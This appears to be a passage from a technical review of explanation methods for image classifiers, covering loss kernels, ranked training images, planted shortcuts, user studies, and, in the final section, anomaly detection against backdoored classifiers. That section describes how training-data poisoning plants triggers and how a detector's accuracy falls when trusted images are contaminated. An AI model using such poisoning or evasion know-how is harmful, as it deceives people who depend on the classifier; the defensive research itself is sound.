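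The rise in lift with the depth of the reference's class may be partly an artefact. In Adam and colleagues' formula, the numerator covers only references at one depth, while the base rate covers all pairs of images. Suppose 12% of images at some level of the hierarchy are dogs and the rest fall into 88 groups of 1% each. Two random images are in the same group 2.3% of the time, but a random neighbour of a dog is another dog 12% of the time, so a dog reference would have a lift of about 5 even with random neighbours. ImageNet has many dog breeds, and they lie deep in WordNet. Computing the base rate from the same references as the numerator would remove the problem.

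The general result is still fairly convincing, partly because related breeds end up close together even though the last layer should push them slightly apart. If a classifier shown any of ten terrier breeds divides the probability it doesn't assign to the correct breed evenly among the other nine, the cosine between the residuals for two breeds is −0.11.

WordNet groups classes by meaning, but the network receives only pixels. Dogs share fur, ears and snouts, and photographs of them also tend to include lawns, sofas and leads. A high taxonomic lift could come from the network using any of these features.

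### Colour matches and category matches

The neighbours also depend on the localisation strength γ. To measure colour lift, Adam and colleagues averaged each image's red, green and blue values, grouped the images by average colour, and checked how often neighbours came from the same group. With weak localisation, neighbours matched in colour far more often than expected by chance. As γ rose, colour lift fell and the lift for WordNet categories rose sharply.

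One possible explanation is the size of the perturbations. Ignoring the training loss, each weight varies with a standard deviation of 1/√γ, which is 0.1 at γ = 100 and 0.028 at γ = 1,300. Inception-v1's first layer applies filters to patches of 7 by 7 pixels with three colour values each. If every weight in a filter receives independent noise with standard deviation s, the filter's output on a patch of uniform colour c changes by a random amount with standard deviation

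$$7\,s\,\|c\|$$

For a colour vector of length 1, this is 0.7 at γ = 100 and 0.19 at γ = 1,300. The correlation between the changes on two patches equals the cosine between their colour vectors, so noise in the first layer disturbs similarly coloured pictures in similar ways, whatever they show. If the program first subtracts the average colour from each picture, as is common, blue and orange point in roughly opposite directions, which would fit the especially low correlations between blue and orange images at γ = 100.

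The other possibility is that weak localisation changes which weights move. The training loss restrains movement along a direction more than the localisation does if the average loss has curvature above γ/(nβ) in that direction. This threshold is 5 at γ = 100 and 65 at γ = 1,300. Directions that separate categories affect the losses on many training images, so the training loss probably curves steeply along them. With weak localisation, the weights would move relatively little along those directions, and flatter directions that have more to do with colour could dominate.

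Running the sampler with γ = 1,300 and nβ = 260, instead of γ = 100 and nβ = 20, could distinguish between these explanations. Multiplying both γ and β by 13 makes every variance 13 times smaller without changing the relative freedom of different directions, at least while the normal approximation holds. If colour matches still dominate, the restrained directions are responsible, but if category matches return, the size of the perturbations is responsible. Sampling noise could explain the low category lift at γ = 100, where the chains contain little independent information, but it wouldn't explain the bias towards the reference's own colour.

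Neither kind of match establishes what the classifier uses. If large perturbations cause the colour matches, those matches may reflect damaged copies of the network more than the trained one. Strong localisation stays closer to the trained network, which is a good reason to prefer it. But choosing γ because the neighbours then fit human categories would build the conclusion into the method. The network may well use colour to tell a lemon from a lime. One could test this by shifting the colours in the pictures and comparing the change in the predicted probabilities with the change caused by other edits that alter the pixels by as much.

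### Animals and things first, then dogs

Adam and colleagues also computed the loss kernel at several points during Inception-v1's training and drew a map of it each time, using the same UMAP settings and excluding same-label pairs.

| Training step | What the map shows |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost no structure, apart from a few unexplained outliers |
| 710 | A weak separation between animals and things |
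| 1,388 | Coherent clusters begin to form, with dogs among the first |
| 3,290 | Many subgroups form separate clusters |
| 5,298 | The clusters are stable and match the WordNet hierarchy |

The order makes sense if one splits the loss into parts. For a picture of a beagle,

$$-\ln p(\text{beagle}) = -\ln p(\text{animal}) - \ln p(\text{dog}\mid\text{animal}) - \ln p(\text{beagle}\mid\text{dog})$$

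where p(animal) is the total probability of all animal classes. If the three probabilities on the right are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25, the parts are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is 2.30. Every animal picture has a part of the first kind. Once the network can tell animals from things but little else, a change to its weights that lowers p(animal) raises the losses on animal pictures together. When it learns to recognise dogs, the second part gives dogs a further reason to vary together.

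The maps therefore support the idea that this network learned broad categories before narrow ones, but they don't show which visual cue it used at step 710. Photographs of animals often include grass, water or leaves, while many objects appear indoors or on plain backgrounds, so a network that had learned only to recognise natural backgrounds could produce a similar map. Testing the checkpoint on animals cut out and placed on white, and on household objects placed on grass, would help to determine whether it relied on the background.

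### Clownfish, churches and chameleons

In 2017, well before the loss kernel, Koh and Liang used influential training images to compare two classifiers on the same clownfish photograph. They concluded that the Inception network had picked up the distinctive look of clownfish, while the support vector machine had matched pictures superficially. The comparison shows that the two models relied on their training images differently. It is weaker evidence about which visual features the network used, because Koh and Liang didn't change the fish's markings and run the network again.

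The dogs in that experiment can be helpful because they lack a feature the clownfish has, so looking for a common property can be the wrong approach. Suppose an activation, measured relative to its average, is 1 for the clownfish and −1 for a dog, perhaps because it responds to orange stripes. The product of the activations is negative, and so is the product of the residuals, because the labels differ. The two minus signs cancel, so the dog gets a positive score. Activations that are never negative can still produce this effect, because multiplying by the inverse Hessian can act like subtracting an average.

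In 2020, Garima and colleagues displayed supporting and opposing training images for ImageNet photographs. With last-layer scores like theirs, the strongest opposing images tend to have similar activations but a competing label, such as the castle images that opposed a church image. If the church, its supporting images and the castles all show stone towers, the network may well detect towers, but it can't be using them to tell the church from the castles. A feature that the supporting images have and the castles lack, such as a cross, is a better candidate.

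Colour might also explain why the losses on the broccoli and jackfruit images varied inversely with the loss on the chameleon image. If recolouring the chameleon brown moved the broccoli up from the bottom of the list, colour would help to explain the ranking. Testing whether the classifier relies on colour would instead require measuring how much the recolouring changes the probability of "chameleon".

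### A waterbird on water

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. The reference image shows a waterbird on water, and so do its five nearest neighbours. The classifier might recognise the bird's body, the water or both. If the candidates include only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, the neighbours can't show which of these it uses, because waterbirds and water always appear together.

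Three toy classifiers show what happens when the candidates include the missing combinations. Each has detectors that output 1 when they fire and 0 otherwise, followed by one layer of weights. The first detects only bodies and the second only backgrounds. The third detects both but gives the background a weight of zero, so its answers depend only on the body. Each detector that a classifier uses adds 3 to the raw score of the matching class. The table gives the last-layer gradient cosine between the reference and each candidate, computed with true labels.

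| Candidate or test | Detects bodies only | Detects backgrounds only | Detects both, uses bodies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Landbird on land | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waterbird on land | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Landbird on water | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Probability of "waterbird" for the reference | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| The same, with the background changed to land | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.953 |

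The first two rows are the same for all three classifiers, so no ranking of those candidates could distinguish the classifiers. The next two rows differ between the classifier that uses only bodies and the one that uses only backgrounds. With predicted labels, the −1 would become 1, because the background classifier classifies a landbird on water as a waterbird. Landbirds on water would then join the top row, which would strongly suggest that something was wrong.

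But even a complete set of candidates can mislead. The classifier in the last column ignores the background when it answers, yet its scores fall when the background changes. The weight from the water detector is zero, but it still has an entry in the loss gradient, since changing that weight would bring the water into play. The score therefore reflects what training could make the classifier use as well as what it uses now. (If the detector fed only into units that had no effect on the output, its gradient entries would be zero.)

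Editing the reference image's background shows whether a classifier uses it. Replacing the water with land leaves the probability of "waterbird" at 0.953 in the two classifiers that use bodies, and lowers it to 0.047 in the one that uses backgrounds. The edit could affect a real network for other reasons, such as unnatural edges around the bird. Pasting the same bird onto a different stretch of water controls for this, and any additional change when the new background is land can then count as an effect of the background. It is important to repeat the test with many birds, because a network may rely on water only when the body is small or partly hidden.

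*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines a score that does this for a whole class. To compute it, one takes images that lack a suspected signal and that the model doesn't assign to the class linked with it, adds the signal, and measures the fraction that switch to that class. In this example, one would put landbirds on water and count how many the classifier now labels as waterbirds. If 180 out of 200 switched, the score would be 0.9.

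### Rankings and planted shortcuts

Someone has to suspect the background before trying this kind of edit. Ranked images would be especially useful if they revealed a shortcut that nobody suspected, and Adebayo and colleagues tested whether they do.

They planted shortcuts in three collections of images: hand radiographs sorted by bone age, knee radiographs sorted by the severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. Each shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, added to training images of a single class. They called a model "spurious" if adding the shortcut moved more than 85% of suitable images into that class, and "normal" if that share was below 10% for every class and shortcut.

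They considered influence-function estimates unreliable for deep networks, so they compressed each network's activations to 1,000 numbers per image and trained a logistic regression on these to imitate the network's outputs. They then ranked the training images by applying influence functions to the regression. The regression's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's. For 150 test images, the rankings had a rank correlation of 0.88 with those from representer points and 0.76 with those from TracIn.

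When the reference image contained the planted signal, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it for spurious models than for normal ones. This held for all three signals, so the rankings could confirm a suspicion that a model relied on a particular signal. When the reference didn't contain the signal, the rankings from spurious and normal models did not differ significantly. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a user needs to know what to look for to choose the right reference.

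The last-layer formula suggests why the choice of reference matters. Suppose one activation responds to the bones and another to the hospital tag, so that an untagged image has activations (1, 0) and a tagged image has (1, 1). If the reference is untagged, tagged and untagged candidates both have a dot product of 1 with it, because the tag's activation is multiplied by zero. A shortcut that is absent from the reference therefore adds nothing to the dot product through its own activation. With cosines, the tagged candidate scores lower, at 0.71 compared with 1 for the untagged candidate.

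Even if every neighbour shown has a tag, the model may not rely on tags. If every training image in a class has one, a ranking that merely favours images with the reference's label will show only tagged images, just as it would show only water backgrounds if every waterbird had water behind it. A test of whether the model relies on tags needs a pool that includes some images with the label but no tag.

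However, the statistical test compared only how many of the top-ranked images had the reference's true class, not whether the images looked different. Two models could score the same while ranking noticeably different images at the top, so the finding for references without the signal is less conclusive than it sounds. In the spurious models, the share of top-ranked images from the right class increased. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this measure, which they took from Hanawa and colleagues, could give people false confidence in a defective model.

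*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also from 2022, argues that some explanation methods may reveal unknown shortcuts after all, and proposes a way to compare explainers of different types. But even if a program can distinguish the explanations of a model that relies on a shortcut from those of a normal model, a person who sees only one model's explanations might notice nothing wrong.

### What people notice

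Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without an explanation, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the classifier for deployment. Only some participants had been told about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings.

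| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad (a map of important pixels) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV (scores for chosen concepts) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

With influential training images, the median was 3 in every condition. Without a warning, these images made people more cautious about the spurious model, but just as cautious about the normal one. Only participants who had received a warning and saw concept scores clearly rejected the spurious model. Concept scores have an advantage here because someone has to choose the shortcut as a concept before the method can score it.

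Medians on a five-point scale can hide smaller differences, and the study didn't use gradient cosines or loss correlations. Participants also had to judge whether they would deploy the model, which is harder than spotting what five pictures have in common. Still, the study is direct evidence that ranked training images didn't help people tell a defective classifier from a sound one. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a large 2021 study in which pixel maps helped users no more than nearest-neighbour training images did, so the difficulty isn't confined to example images.

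More recent studies offer better designs for finding out what viewers see. *FaCT* (2025), which introduces a model that explains its decisions through learned concepts, showed people the ten images that activated each concept most strongly. For 200 of its own concepts, it used two versions of the question, one with the relevant parts of each image marked and one without. No participant saw both versions for the same concept. This design can separate the effect of the pictures from the effect of the marking. But the 460 questions were divided among ten groups and only 38 responses were complete, so about four people judged each question.

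*EPIC* (2025), which explains image classifiers by showing prototypes, recruited online workers until it had 60 valid responses for each dataset. It excluded anyone who gave the same answer to every question. Neither study used images ranked by loss, but both designs would work with them. One could show participants a row of top-ranked candidates beside a row of random candidates with matching labels, and ask which row belongs to the reference. A participant who guessed would get at least 15 out of 20 right only about 2% of the time. Success would show that the ranked images have something visible in common beyond their labels, which would support claim 3 but not claim 4.

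### Detecting unusual computation with trusted images

The best recent evidence for claim 2, that tied losses can reflect shared computation, comes from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), which uses loss correlations to find inputs that a network handles unusually. The method starts with trusted images, on which the network is known to behave normally. It perturbs the weights and correlates the loss on each new image with the losses on the trusted ones. If the correlations are low, the trusted images don't account for the network's answer and the method flags the new image.

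The main tests used backdoored classifiers. To create a backdoor, an attacker alters some training images so that the classifier learns to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a trigger, such as a faint blended pattern. The classifier still handles ordinary images normally, so it can classify one image as an airplane because of its wings and another because of the trigger. The method uses predicted labels, so both images have the label "airplane", and a difference in their loss correlations must come from something other than the label.

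Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested a standard ResNet-18 on four image datasets, with up to seven kinds of attack that poisoned 5% of the training images. They scored each defence by how much it reduced the attacks' success, minus any loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Doing nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect defence approaches 1. Their best method for judging images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. A version that also compared the new images with each other averaged 0.97. When 0.1% of the training images were poisoned, the two methods' averages fell to 0.63 and 0.70.

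These scores are somewhat optimistic, because each detection method used the threshold that gave it the best result, which a real user wouldn't know. As well as using correlation, the best one-at-a-time method penalised differences in the average and variance of the losses. Images with triggers tend to have higher and more variable losses under perturbation, so this fragility accounts for some of the method's success. But plain correlation, averaged within each class, still scored 0.91.

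A small experiment supports the idea that the trigger uses different directions in weight space. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained a network of about 12,500 weights on shrunken handwritten digits, first normally and then with a backdoor. They ranked directions by how sharply the loss on trusted images curves along them. The 208 most sharply curved directions contained 90% of the squared gradient length for ordinary digits, but it took 1,605 to reach the same share for digits with the trigger. This suggests that the backdoor relies more on weight changes that hardly affect ordinary digits, although they note that larger networks may differ.

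The method also worked on images without a planted trigger. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the version that compares new images with each other detected four kinds of adversarial image (images altered slightly to cause a mistake), with AUCs between 0.88 and 0.98. Results were more mixed for pictures from outside the training classes. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the method's best AUC was 0.865 for unfamiliar pictures that resemble the training data, against 0.906 for a simple nearest-neighbour method. For very different pictures, it was 0.939 against 0.930. These tests replaced the loss with a measure of how much all the predicted probabilities changed.

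The correlations do not identify the feature that the network used. A low correlation with every trusted airplane shows that something unusual happened, but a person still has to find the trigger. The method also depends on the trusted images being free of whatever it is meant to detect. When 5% of them contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUC for class-averaged correlation fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Adding images with a different trigger had almost no effect, but this is a weak test because the network had presumably never learned to respond to that trigger.

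Natural shortcuts are harder to detect than backdoors because they are usually common in the trusted images too. If all the trusted waterbirds are on water, a classifier that uses only the water will produce high correlations for a new waterbird on water, and the method will treat the classifier's answer as normal.
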